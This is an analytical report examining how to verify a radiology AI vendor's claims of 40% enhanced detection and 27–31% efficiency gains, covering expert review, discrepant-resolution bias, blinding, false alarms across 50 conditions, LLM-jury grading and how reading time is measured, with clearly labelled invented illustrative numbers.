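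Kottler helped define enhanced detection as the gain that a radiologist and model could achieve together. In *Proving Value with Qualitative and Quantitative Metrics*, she describes the enhanced detection rate as theoretical and warns that it can overstate the benefit, because radiologists would have to accept every correct AI result and ignore every wrong one to achieve it. She therefore compares the rate calculated before deployment with the rate observed afterwards. In her examples from Radiology Partners, the observed rates for brain bleeds and pulmonary embolism were well below the theoretical ones.

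Those examples come from the same corporate group, though from models already in use rather than Cognita's. They are a good reason to treat the 40% as a ceiling unless Mosaic shows that radiologists recorded the findings while using the drafts. Radiologists might accept a larger share of findings from drafts than from pop-up alerts, because the finding is already in the text and they have to delete it to reject it. But the same habit of leaving the draft alone could also make them miss findings they would have reported unaided. If they accepted 280 of the additions but overlooked 30 such findings, the net gain would be 25%.

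### Do radiologists miss that many findings?

A pooled gain of 40% would mean that the original reports lacked at least 29% of the findings. Whether that is believable depends on the condition. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the type of abnormality.

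Four sources give figures for particular findings. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* compared routine written reports on chest X-rays with the consensus of two radiologists who re-read the X-rays, with CT where it was available. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites a study by Tam and colleagues in which three radiologists looked for suspicious lung nodules. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists searched CT scans for 989 liver lesions, some of which were metastases from bowel cancer. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* covers brain bleeds on emergency CT, read by radiologists who could see the results from AI software.

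The last column below is calculated from the sensitivity. It shows the gain a perfect second reader would achieve by finding everything the radiologists missed.

| Finding | Radiologists' sensitivity | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lung lesions on chest X-ray, routine reports | 52% | 92% |
| All liver lesions on CT | 61% | 64% |
| Lung nodules on chest X-ray | 69% to 86% | 16% to 45% |
| Bowel cancer metastases in the liver on CT | 78% | 28% |
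| Brain bleeds on CT, with AI available | 98.9% | 1.1% |

A 40% gain is plausible for lung lesions. At its most sensitive setting, the software in that study detected 83% of the lesions, while the written reports caught 52%. Out of every 100 lesions, the software must therefore have found at least 31 that the reports missed. Adding those to the reports' 52 would increase the number detected by at least about 60%. The researchers caution that the software's share of false findings could also be considerably higher at that setting.

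A 40% increase looks unattainable for brain bleeds. Even the figure in Aidoc's summary is only 5.3%. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study of 9,954 head CTs in which radiologists were about 99.5% accurate at detecting bleeds and did not improve significantly with AI. Radiology Partners named brain bleeds among the conditions when it announced Cognita's early results, so the November study may well have included them. If 10 of the 50 conditions gained only 5% each, the other 40 would have to average about 49% for the mean to reach 40%.

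These comparisons also depend on what is counted. The liver study counted lesions. By that count, a radiologist who reports three of a patient's five metastases has missed 40%, but has still found that the cancer has spread. Brady and colleagues' formula counts exams, so that patient's exam would add nothing to the gain.

### Missed findings and findings left out

Some of the extra 40% are probably findings that radiologists saw but didn't report, like the old rib fractures mentioned earlier. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* gives the same caution about its own comparison, because radiologists, unlike the software, evaluate findings as soon as they detect them.

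Findings that radiologists noticed but left out as unimportant could account for much of the 40%. Suppose 250 of the 400 added findings were of this kind. Radiologists would then have missed 150 of the 1,150 findings worth reporting, or 13%, instead of 400 of all 1,400 findings, or 29%. The gain in findings worth reporting would be 15%.

But deliberate omission can't explain every missing finding. In the liver study, radiologists who were asked to detect every lesion, important or not, still found only 61%. They found 78% of the metastases, so the lesions they missed were disproportionately the less dangerous ones.

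A signed report doesn't show what its author noticed, so a retrospective study cannot fully separate the two. But experts can judge whether each added finding belonged in the report and check whether an earlier report had already recorded it. They would need to define importance carefully, because calcium in the heart's arteries, for example, may be irrelevant to a scan for pneumonia but useful to the patient's family doctor.

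A hospital can get a first impression from its own exams. In the March interview with Hall, Poff said that 10 to 20 real cases often gave his team a very good sense of a model, especially cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. A sample that size is enough to notice that most of the additions are old fractures, but too small to measure a rate. If 15 of 20 additions were trivial, the true share of trivial additions could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

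### The table to ask Mosaic for

A buyer should ask for the counts for each condition, since they can be used to calculate every percentage above. Poff's *Deep Dive on Clinical AI Metrics* adds two useful measures to enhanced detection. The "number needed to benefit" appears to be the number of exams needed to find one extra case, such as the 125 above. The "gain-to-pain ratio" compares extra cases with false alarms.

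The second of these can be very poor for a rare condition even when the model is accurate. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports results for an Aidoc model that detects aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which was present in 0.3% of exams. The model had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 98.9%, but its gain-to-pain ratio was 0.03. If the ratio is extra cases divided by false alarms, as the name suggests, the model raised about 33 false alarms for each extra dissection it found.

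The table below has the rows Mosaic would need to fill in for all 50 conditions. The three conditions and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Old rib fracture | Lung nodule | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True findings in the original reports | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, number the model also found | 150 | 240 | 95 |
| Confirmed findings the model added | 160 | 90 | 10 |
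| Relative gain | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Extra findings per 1,000 exams | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Additions that experts judged important | 8 | 60 | 10 |
| False findings in the drafts | 60 | 120 | 40 |
| Additions that radiologists kept | 40 | 65 | 9 |

The mean gain here is 40% and the pooled gain is 43%. The pooled gain is 19% if we count only the additions that radiologists kept, and 13% if we count only those that experts judged important. Old rib fractures contribute most to the headline figure, but experts judged only 8 of those 160 additions important.

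## Checking how findings were confirmed and errors counted

The 40% figure depends on someone deciding which of the model's additions were real. Mosaic says experts did this for its 237,000 exams. It is unclear how many experts took part, whether they knew which findings came from the model, whether they reviewed every addition or only a sample, and whether they checked any exams on which the model and the original report agreed. Each of these can change the results.

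### Comparing reports with a model's output at scale

In a large retrospective comparison, software first lists the conditions mentioned in each original report. A program then compares that list with the model's output, and experts examine the disagreements. If there are too many to examine, the experts review a sample and the researchers apply the resulting rates to the rest.

Aidoc describes a small study of this type, which looked for missed brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in 2,615 CT exams. Software sorted the reports by whether they identified an aneurysm, and an image model analyzed the scans. Three neuroradiologists reviewed the cases where the two disagreed and, by majority vote, confirmed 23 of 34 suspected misses.

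Three people can easily review 34 scans, but Mosaic's study covered 50 conditions and more than 237,000 exams, which makes nearly 12 million pairs of exam and condition. Many of these pairs are irrelevant, such as a head CT and a broken ankle. Even if only one million were relevant and the model disagreed with the report on 1% of them, experts would have had 10,000 cases to review, so they probably reviewed a sample.

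Kottler described such a method in her December 2026 interview with Hall. A language model extracts information from the reports and compares it with the AI's output to sort the exams into those where the two agree (concordant) and those where they disagree (discordant). Radiologists then review a subset of each and extrapolate to the larger dataset. Kottler was talking about monitoring AI after deployment, so her account does not show what Mosaic did in the 237,000-exam study.

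The extraction step can inflate the detection figure. In the earlier illustration of a 40% gain, the model adds 400 real findings to the 1,000 in the original reports. If the extraction software overlooks 50 of the 1,000, and the model found 42 of those 50, the 42 will look like additions. Experts who see only the images will confirm them, because they are real. The measured gain becomes 442 divided by 950, or 47%. Experts can prevent this by also reading the original reports.

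*The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) describes language models as able to produce accurate labels from reports at scale, without custom training for each use. But radiologists' wording can be hard to interpret. In "no evidence of consolidation, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the "no" applies to all three conditions, and "possible effusion" neither confirms an effusion nor rules it out. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) tested how well software could spot mismatches between a report and an image classifier's scores. A small language model they trained for the task was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules. Without that training, the same model scored close to the 50% expected by chance.

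Those scores came from reports that two automatic labelers had labeled the same way. On a second set that included reports the labelers disagreed on, accuracy fell to 93.4% and 75.3%. A study that drops ambiguous reports will therefore probably make its extraction software look more accurate than it is.

### Errors that the radiologist and the model share

Reviewing only disagreements, which statisticians call discrepant resolution, saves a lot of work but treats every agreement as correct. FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of the method's problems. A signed radiology report is an imperfect standard, and the Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reported that an FDA draft had called discrepant resolution inadequate on its own for judging a new test against such a standard.

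The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe 10,000 chest X-rays that a radiologist and a model have both checked for lung nodules.

| Original report | Model | Exams | Nodule really present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | Nodule | 300 | 285 |
| Nodule | No nodule | 50 | 40 |
| No nodule | Nodule | 200 | 130 |
| No nodule | No nodule | 9,450 | 95 |

Experts who review only the 250 disagreements will find 170 nodules. They will assume that all 300 nodules in the first row are real and that the last row contains none, so they will count 470 nodules instead of the true total of 550.

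| | Experts review disagreements only | Experts review everything |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with a nodule | 470 | 550 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 72% | 59% |
| Model's sensitivity | 91% | 75% |
| Radiologists' errors (missed and false) | 140 | 250 |
| Model's errors (missed and false) | 110 | 220 |
| Enhanced detection | 38% | 40% |

Enhanced detection barely changes, because every added finding is a disagreement that the experts have reviewed. This bias therefore has little effect on Mosaic's 40%, but it does affect sensitivity and error rates. The hidden errors add equally to the radiologists' and the model's totals, so the model still makes 30 fewer errors, though both make far more than the first column shows.

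The comparison becomes unfair if experts review only the model's additions. In the example, they would see the 130 nodules that the radiologists missed and the model's 70 false alarms, but not the 40 nodules that only the radiologists found. The model would appear to make about half as many errors as the radiologists, when it actually makes 88% as many.

A study of another Aidoc aneurysm model seems to have this blind spot. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital system, compared the model with radiologists on 3,856 CT exams. The model added 55 true cases, a gain of 39%. Sensitivity was 71.8% for the radiologists and 84.6% for the model.

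These percentages fit 195 exams with an aneurysm, of which the radiologists reported 140 and the model 165, with 110 in common. The 110 shared cases, the 55 that only the model found and the 30 that only the radiologists found add up to 195. The total therefore includes no aneurysm that both missed, as one would expect if the researchers had treated agreement as proof. If the model was as likely to find an aneurysm that the radiologists missed as one they reported, both missed about 15 more. Counting those, sensitivity would be 67% for the radiologists and 79% for the model.

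Experts can remedy this by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements. In the invented example, if they checked 500 of the 9,450 exams in the last row, they would expect to find about five nodules, or 1%, which projects to about 95 in the whole row. This estimate is rough, because finding five in 500 is statistically compatible with about 30 to 220 nodules in the row. A sample of 2,000 would narrow that range to about 60 to 145.

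Rare conditions need larger samples. If experts find no cases in 500 exams, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 57 cases in the row. A study of 50 conditions could reduce the work by having experts check each sampled exam for all 50 at once.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the radiologist has seen the model's output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software or become less critical of it, and the rate of agreement alone does not show which.

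Radiologists' exposure to the AI also affects which disagreements remain. DOTmed describes a pulmonary embolism study in which reviewers sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. They confirmed about 14% of the AI's apparent additions, compared with 68% in the study of 2,615 exams. The embolism study describes its radiologists as "AI-informed", so they may have already considered and rejected many of these flags.

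Mosaic's study was retrospective, so the radiologists may have signed the original reports without seeing the model's drafts. If so, their agreement with the model is more informative than agreement in live use.

### How many experts have to agree

Experts often disagree about whether a finding is real or a report is wrong, so the result depends on how many of them must confirm it. For example, in *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, Yifan Peng and colleagues at Weill Cornell Medicine ran two language models on 55,339 chest X-ray reports to look for errors in the text, such as "left" instead of "right" or a missing "no". Both models flagged the same error in 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of those.

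Of the 200 reports, both radiologists confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. The models' accuracy was therefore 49.5% if both radiologists had to confirm an error, or 81.5% if one was enough. The radiologists disagreed on 64 reports, almost a third.

If Mosaic's experts disagreed that often and only one of two had to confirm a finding, requiring both to confirm it would reduce the gain from 40% to about 24%. If Mosaic already required both, accepting either would raise the gain to about 66%. These estimates are rough because experts judging images may disagree more or less often than radiologists judging errors in text.

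In another invented example, the original reports contain 1,250 true findings and the model proposes 1,000 additions, of which 500 are real, so the true gain is 40%. Each expert independently accepts 90% of the real additions and 20% of the false ones.

| Rule | Additions confirmed | Share of these that are real | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 550 | 82% | 44% |
| Either of two says yes | 675 | 73% | 54% |
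| Both of two say yes | 425 | 95% | 34% |
| Majority of three | 538 | 90% | 43% |

Requiring both experts to agree keeps out most false findings but also rejects some real ones. Using the majority view of three experts is more accurate but takes more expert time. In practice the experts' mistakes won't be independent, because they can all misread the same faint shadow, so adding reviewers helps less than it does in the table.

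The required level of certainty can matter even more. *Worthwhile or Not?* reports on software that looked for aneurysms in 854 routine brain MRI exams. It detected 16 aneurysms if the researchers counted only the most certain ones, 32 if they included the next level of certainty and 66 if they included the lowest. None of the 34 in the lowest group was in the original reports, so counting them would make the software appear to add far more findings. For 23 of the 34, the recommendation was a follow-up MRI, and for seven it was to do nothing.

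How the experts choose their sample also matters. Peng's radiologists reviewed 50 reports for each of four error types, regardless of how common each type was among the 606. To estimate the accuracy for all 606, a researcher would have to weight each type by its actual share. Mosaic would face the same problem with 50 conditions. A random sample of 200 additions would contain an average of four per condition, and most of the 200 would probably involve the most common conditions.

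### Hiding where a finding came from

An expert who knows that a finding came from the model may judge it too generously or too strictly. Experts who work for the company selling the model have a reason to be generous, even if they don't realize it. Researchers therefore try to hide the source of each finding (blinding). In a review of Aidoc's report-drafting AI, for example, the radiologists did not know which reports it had helped to write, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

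If experts review only findings that the model added, they will soon work out that someone else left these findings out and that their job is to confirm them, even if the model's name has been removed. Researchers can mix in findings from the original reports and findings that they know to be false. They can also rewrite every finding in a standard form, such as "nodule, right upper lobe", because the phrasing may reveal which findings came from the model.

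An expert is also more likely to see a nodule when asked "Is there a nodule in the right upper lobe?" than when asked to read the whole X-ray. A direct question helps decide whether a faint finding is real, but the answer is weak evidence of whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the finding unaided.

### Later scans and biopsies

Even a large panel of blinded experts cannot identify a finding that isn't visible on the image, so the lung nodule test that DQBM describes relied on CT. For a suspected cancer, a biopsy is even stronger evidence. A later X-ray can confirm a doubtful fracture, because healing bone becomes visible after a few weeks.

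A later scan can't always show whether a finding was correct, because the patient's condition may have changed. A slightly collapsed lung can re-expand within days, and pneumonia can clear or develop between two scans. If a CT a week later shows no collapse, the model may still have been right about the original X-ray.

The larger problem for a retrospective study is that doctors don't order later tests at random. A patient whose report mentions a nodule will often get a CT, but if the radiologist missed the nodule, the patient will get one only for some other reason, such as worsening symptoms. The extra findings that make up Mosaic's 40% are therefore the least likely to have a later scan or biopsy that could confirm them. Restricting the study to patients with later tests would leave a sicker group in which serious findings were more common.

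A reasonable compromise is to use expert review for most findings and report separately how many of the added findings had later evidence and how often that evidence supported the model. A prospective study could also offer a more accurate test to a random sample of patients, though an extra CT would expose them to radiation.

### What comparable or lower error rates can mean

Mosaic says its models had error rates "comparable to or lower than" those of the original reports. It could have counted missed findings, false findings or both as errors, and it could have counted them per exam, per finding or per report with at least one mistake. Radiology Partners' November 2025 claim of up to four times fewer errors covered only "significant" errors, and it is unclear whether the November 2026 comparison has the same limit.

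The Northwell aneurysm study shows how much the definition matters. It reported positive predictive values of 92.7% for the radiologists and 78.2% for the model. With the counts above, these values imply 11 false alarms by the radiologists and 46 by the model.

| | Radiologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed aneurysms | 55 | 30 |
| False alarms | 11 | 46 |
| All errors | 66 | 76 |
| Errors as a share of 3,856 exams | 1.7% | 2.0% |
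| Specificity | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The model raised four times as many false alarms, yet a company could truthfully say that it missed a smaller share of aneurysms and had a comparable overall error rate. Specificity also looks comparable, because the two figures differ by only one percentage point.

A model might make fewer errors than the original reports on average across 50 conditions, but more errors on the most dangerous ones. Errors should therefore be counted for each condition, with missed findings separated from false ones. The same experts should judge the model and the original reports by the same rules.

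### False alarms across 50 conditions

A small error rate adds up when a model checks for many conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that it checks 1,000 mostly normal exams for 50 conditions and has a specificity of 99% for each. The expected number of false flags is:

$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times (1 - 0.99) = 500$$

This averages one false flag for every two exams. If the errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, so about 39% of exams will have at least one false flag.

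Suppose also that the original reports for these exams contain 200 true findings. A 40% gain would add 80 more, but radiologists would have to separate them from 500 false flags. At a specificity of 99.9%, there would be 50 false flags, so most of the additions would be real.

Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* shows that 99.9% specificity is achievable for at least one condition. Northwestern's model reached it when flagging unexpected collapsed lungs in almost 98,000 studies, which implies roughly 100 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 72.7%, so it missed more than a quarter of the cases. High specificity is harder to achieve for findings with vaguer boundaries, such as mild enlargement of the heart.

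The figure of 500 is probably too high for Mosaic. Not every exam can show all 50 conditions, and if only 15 were relevant to each exam, the total would fall to 150. Radiologists also do not write 500 false findings per 1,000 exams, so if Mosaic's error rates include false findings and are comparable to those of the original reports, its average specificity must be well above 99%.

### The FDA contract to test language models as judges

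The FDA is paying Cognita to study whether language models can take over much of this checking. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month, $1.29 million research contract that took effect on 22 June 2026. Two of Cognita's founders, Chaudhari (principal investigator) and Blankemeier (co-investigator), lead the work.

Cognita will use a panel of several language models to grade reports written by radiologists and by AI for about one million exams. The software combines the models' grades and sends unusual cases and clinically significant disagreements to radiologists, who decide whether the problem came from the model that wrote the report, from disagreement within the panel or from ambiguity.

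The main benefit is scale, since a conventional study, in which radiologists read every case, may include only a few hundred exams. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in 300 exams but would appear about 1,000 times in a million. Cognita also plans to compare results across patient groups, care settings and scanner manufacturers, which a small study cannot do reliably.

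The panel builds on GREEN, an earlier method for finding clinically meaningful differences between a radiologist's report and AI-generated text. In GREEN, the radiologist's report is used as the truth, so if the radiologist missed a nodule that the model found, a comparison of the two texts would count the correct finding as an error. A panel that reads only text can detect the disagreement, but someone has to look at the image to resolve it.

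Using several models to grade reports reduces errors only to the extent that the models make different ones. Suppose three models each grade 90% of reports correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the majority will be right 90% of the time, the same as one model.

Shared errors are likely, because language models learn from similar text and developers often train one model on another's output. For example, one of Peng's two proofreading models was GPT-4, and the researchers had trained the other partly on reports GPT-4 had written. The two models flagged the same error in each of the 606 reports, but both radiologists confirmed only about half of the sample they reviewed. The judges may also share errors with the model that drafts the reports. If they all rely on the same common report patterns, the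 judges may accept "no pleural effusion" when the X-ray shows an effusion.

Sending only disagreements to radiologists would hide these shared errors, as it does in a comparison between one radiologist and one model. If the whole panel were wrong about 2% of one million reports, 20,000 mistakes would go unreviewed. Cognita could estimate that number by having radiologists check a random sample of the unanimous grades against the images. It could also insert known errors into reports to see how many the panel catches.

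## Measuring the time that draft reports save

Mosaic's other headline figures are gains in efficiency of 27% on CT and 31% on X-ray when radiologists started from a draft report. In Hall's December interview, Kottler gave figures of 20% for CT and about 31% for X-ray. Mosaic does not seem to have explained the difference for CT.

The title of the Mosaic Clinical Technologies release attributes the gains in detection and efficiency to one study. But if radiologists signed the original reports without seeing a draft, those exams can't show how much time a draft saves. The efficiency gain more likely comes from the eight million reports that Kottler mentioned. That is far too many for an experiment, so software most likely logged the times during routine work. The group could collect that many quickly, since its radiologists now produce more than 100,000 reports a day with Mosaic Clinical Technologies'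 dictation software.

### Less time per exam or more exams per hour

Mosaic does not appear to have defined "efficiency". It could mean that each exam takes less time or that radiologists finish more exams per hour, and the same percentage is worth more in the first case. If $c$ is the cut in time per exam and $g$ is the gain in exams per hour, then:

$$g = \frac{c}{1-c} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

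A radiologist who spends 10 minutes on each CT reads six an hour. If the time per exam falls by 27%, to 7.3 minutes, the radiologist can read 8.2 exams an hour, or 37% more. If the radiologist instead reads 27% more exams an hour, each takes 7.9 minutes, a cut of only 21%.

That 21% is close to Kottler's 20%, so the two CT figures could be the same result in different units. If so, the X-ray figures should differ too, because 31% more exams per hour is a 24% cut in time. But both sources give 31% for X-rays.

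Other researchers have used "efficiency" to mean a cut in time. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied draft reports at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Chicago. They reported a 15.5% increase in "documentation efficiency", based on a fall in the average time per X-ray from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Measured in exams per hour, the gain is 18%. Mosaic may be using the word the same way, but this is a guess.

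### The effect on a whole working day

Drafts for CT and X-ray do nothing to shorten the time a radiologist spends on MRI, ultrasound, procedures or phone calls. Suppose, for illustration, that a radiologist works eight hours and spends 60% of that time, or 288 minutes, on exams for which drafts are available. A 27% cut in the time for those exams saves 78 minutes, or 16% of the day. If the radiologist fills the 78 minutes with the same mix of work, the day's output rises by 19%. In general, when a share $s$ of the working time is eligible, the increase in output is:

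$$\frac{1}{1 - s\,c} - 1$$

The table applies this to each of the reported figures, as if it held for all of the eligible work.

| Reported gain | If it means | Cut in time per eligible exam | Minutes saved in eight hours | Increase in the day's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (CT, Kottler) | More exams per hour | 17% | 48 | 11% |
| 20% (CT, Kottler) | Less time per exam | 20% | 58 | 14% |
| 27% (CT, release) | More exams per hour | 21% | 61 | 15% |
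| 27% (CT, release) | Less time per exam | 27% | 78 | 19% |
| 31% (X-ray, both) | More exams per hour | 24% | 68 | 17% |
| 31% (X-ray, both) | Less time per exam | 31% | 89 | 23% |

The CT estimate ranges from 48 to 78 minutes because the figure and its definition are uncertain. A department that planned its staffing around 37% more exams would be badly short of radiologists in every row.

The 60% here is a share of working time. A share of exams can be misleading because X-rays are quick to read. If a radiologist reads 60 X-rays at two minutes each and 40 other exams at nine minutes each, X-rays are 60% of the exams but only a quarter of the eight hours spent reading. Cutting X-ray time by 31% would save 37 minutes.

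A buyer would find hours saved per shift more useful than a percentage saved per exam. Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) describes a product from the company Rad AI that writes the impression from the radiologist's own dictation and reportedly saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, or 11%.

### What other studies have found

The Northwestern study is the closest parallel to Mosaic's figures because its radiologists used the drafts in their ordinary work. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays reported from a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists reported shortly before they started using drafts.

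*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited a draft report and another wrote a report without a draft.

Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham and colleagues had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without draft reports, in a study published in *Radiology* in 2025. Diagnostic Imaging reported the results in *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*.

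The largest study of CT tested software that detects and measures lung nodules but doesn't draft reports. Researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 19,190 chest CTs from the year before the hospital introduced the software with 20,133 from the year after, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*.

The table also includes the 2024 test of CheXagent by Chen and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest.

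| Study | Time without AI | Time with AI | Cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, all X-rays | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, chest X-rays | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | 18.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, chest X-rays | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 42% |
| Erasmus, chest CT with nodule software | 21.3 minutes (median) | 18.2 minutes (median) | 14.6% |
| CheXagent, trainees | 156.4 seconds | 99.9 seconds | 36% |
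| CheXagent, senior radiologists | 83.0 seconds (trainee's draft) | 79.7 seconds (CheXagent's draft) | 4%, not significant |

In the last row, the senior radiologists started from a draft both times, so the result shows that they could edit CheXagent's drafts about as fast as a trainee's. It doesn't show whether editing either kind of draft was faster than writing the report themselves, which is the comparison that matters for Mosaic's customers.

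Mosaic's 31% for X-ray is well above the two results from patient care, 15.5% and 18.3%, and below the 36% and 42% from reader tests. It could still be right, because the Northwestern drafts date from 2023 and 2024 and came from a model with only about 211 million parameters, and a newer model may well save more time. None of these studies measured drafts for CT, so we can't use them to check Mosaic's 27% for CT.

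### When the clock starts and stops

The time for an X-ray without AI ranges from 34 to 189 seconds in the table. Some of that difference must come from what each study timed, which can be the whole exam or only part of it.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist spends six minutes looking at a CT and four minutes dictating the report. With a draft, the radiologist spends six and a half minutes looking, because they also have to compare the draft with the images, and one and a half minutes editing. The exam now takes eight minutes instead of ten, a cut of 20%. A clock that starts when the radiologist opens the report would show a cut of 62%, because it leaves out the time spent looking at the images, including the extra half-minute.

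Radiologists' impressions suggest that drafts save time mostly in the writing. In the CheXagent test, the senior radiologists said the model's drafts made writing more efficient in 61.3% of cases, but made interpreting the image more efficient in only 7.5%. A study that times only the writing will therefore tend to produce a larger percentage saving than one that also times the interpretation. The saving in the CheXagent test was probably also larger because the reports were typed, whereas most radiologists dictate. Chen and colleagues recommended a comparison with dictated reports.

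Timing a longer interval also has problems. At Erasmus, the measured time ran from when someone first opened the exam until someone authorized the final report, so it probably included phone calls, interruptions and any wait for a supervisor. The saving in actual reading time could be larger or smaller than 14.6%. The researchers used the median, which keeps a few exams left open for a long time from distorting the result, but multiplying a median by the number of exams doesn't give the total time saved.

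A study can also time only part of the work. Bai and colleagues timed the junior radiologists, but not the senior radiologist who had to review and correct each report before the hospital released it. Better drafts might shorten that review, as the researchers suggest, or a new kind of mistake might lengthen it.

Mosaic's wording has varied. It spoke of "read time" in November 2025, and *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) described the 18% gain from March as one in "interpretation efficiency". Both phrases suggest that the measured time includes looking at the images, but only a definition would confirm this. A hospital can also check the result without timing reads, by counting how many exams of each type its radiologists sign per shift before and after they get drafts.

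### Choosing a fair comparison

In a before-and-after study, the measured time saving includes the effects of everything else that changed along with the software. The Erasmus exams date from September 2021 to May 2024, so the first year probably included waves of COVID-19 that affected which patients had chest CTs. The largest cut in time, 41.1%, was for scans synchronized with the heartbeat. Doctors usually order these to examine the heart or the aorta, so it is hard to see how nodule software could have saved so much time on them. A new template, a change in staff or a different mix of patients may partly explain the cut.

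Studies usually use a control group to check for a general speed-up. At Northwestern, each radiologist who used drafts was paired with one in the same section who did not. The control group reported 10,897 X-rays before the drafts were introduced and the same number afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that its speed had changed. A general speed-up is therefore less likely to explain the 15.5%.

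Having the same radiologist read the same exam twice removes differences between patients and between readers, but the radiologist may remember the exam. Hong's radiologists seem to have read each X-ray unaided first, then adapted their reports after seeing the draft. If so, some of the 42% time saving may come from familiarity with the X-rays. Researchers can reduce this effect by leaving several weeks between the two readings and having radiologists read half the exams with the draft first.

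Bai and colleagues avoided the memory problem by giving each X-ray to two different people, but the group with drafts might have contained faster radiologists. Timing both groups without drafts beforehand would reveal this, as would swapping the groups halfway through.

The number of radiologists matters as well as the number of exams. The Northwestern study included nearly 24,000 X-rays, but only 12 radiologists read the chest X-rays with drafts and 15 read the others. The average saving of 29.4 seconds had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true figure could plausibly be from 8 to 51 seconds, or 4% to 27%. Eight million reports would give a very precise average for the radiologists who wrote them, but if most came from a few enthusiastic practices, the average might not hold elsewhere.

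Researchers also have to decide whether to average over radiologists or over exams. A department's staffing depends on the total saving, which Huang and colleagues put at just over 63 hours. That is about 19 seconds per X-ray, not 29. One possible reason for the gap is that their statistical model gave radiologists who read few X-rays more weight than their share of the exams would justify, and the busiest users saved less time.

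### Who uses the drafts, and for which exams

If radiologists can choose when to use a draft, they may choose it for the exams that would have been quick anyway. Suppose that drafts save no time. Of 100 exams, 50 are easy and take one minute each, and 50 are hard and take three. Radiologists use drafts for 40 of the easy exams and 10 of the hard ones.

| | Easy exams | Hard exams | Average time |
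|---|---|---|---|
| With a draft | 40 | 10 | 1.4 minutes |
| Without a draft | 10 | 40 | 2.6 minutes |

The drafts appear to cut the time by 46%. The error would be just as large with eight million exams, because a bigger sample doesn't correct a biased choice of exams. A study can avoid this error by comparing all exams for which a draft was available, whether or not the radiologist used it, with similar exams from before drafts were available. Mosaic has not said whether it did this.

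Radiologists who like drafts also use them more. The Northwestern analysis included only radiologists who had used a draft for at least 10 X-rays, which left out anyone who tried a few and gave up. So the 15.5% is a fair estimate for people who keep using drafts, but probably too high for a department that requires everyone to use them.

Individual results vary widely. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* reports that some radiologists in the study gained as much as 40%, and quotes Samir Abboud, the head of emergency radiology, saying the system "doubled our efficiency". Doubled efficiency would mean a 50% cut in time, more than three times the measured average. The announcement also mentions gains of up to 80% in later, unpublished work. An average for all users and the range across individual radiologists would be far more useful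 to a buyer than any of these figures.

A study's choice of exams can leave out much of the difficulty of normal work. Bai and colleagues included only patients who had no earlier chest X-rays, and Hong's radiologists did not compare the X-rays with previous ones. In practice, radiologists often must decide whether a shadow has grown since last year, and a draft that gets this wrong can take a long time to correct.

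But drafts can save time on harder exams too. When an X-ray had three or more findings, Bai's junior radiologists took 165.1 seconds with a draft and 197.6 without. That saved 32.5 seconds, compared with 27.0 overall, though the percentage cut was slightly smaller, at 16.4% compared with 18.3%. For another 50 patients, who had both a front and a side view, drafts cut the time by about 22%. At Northwestern, X-rays of other parts of the body took 33.3 seconds longer than chest X-rays, and there was no evidence that drafts helped less with them.

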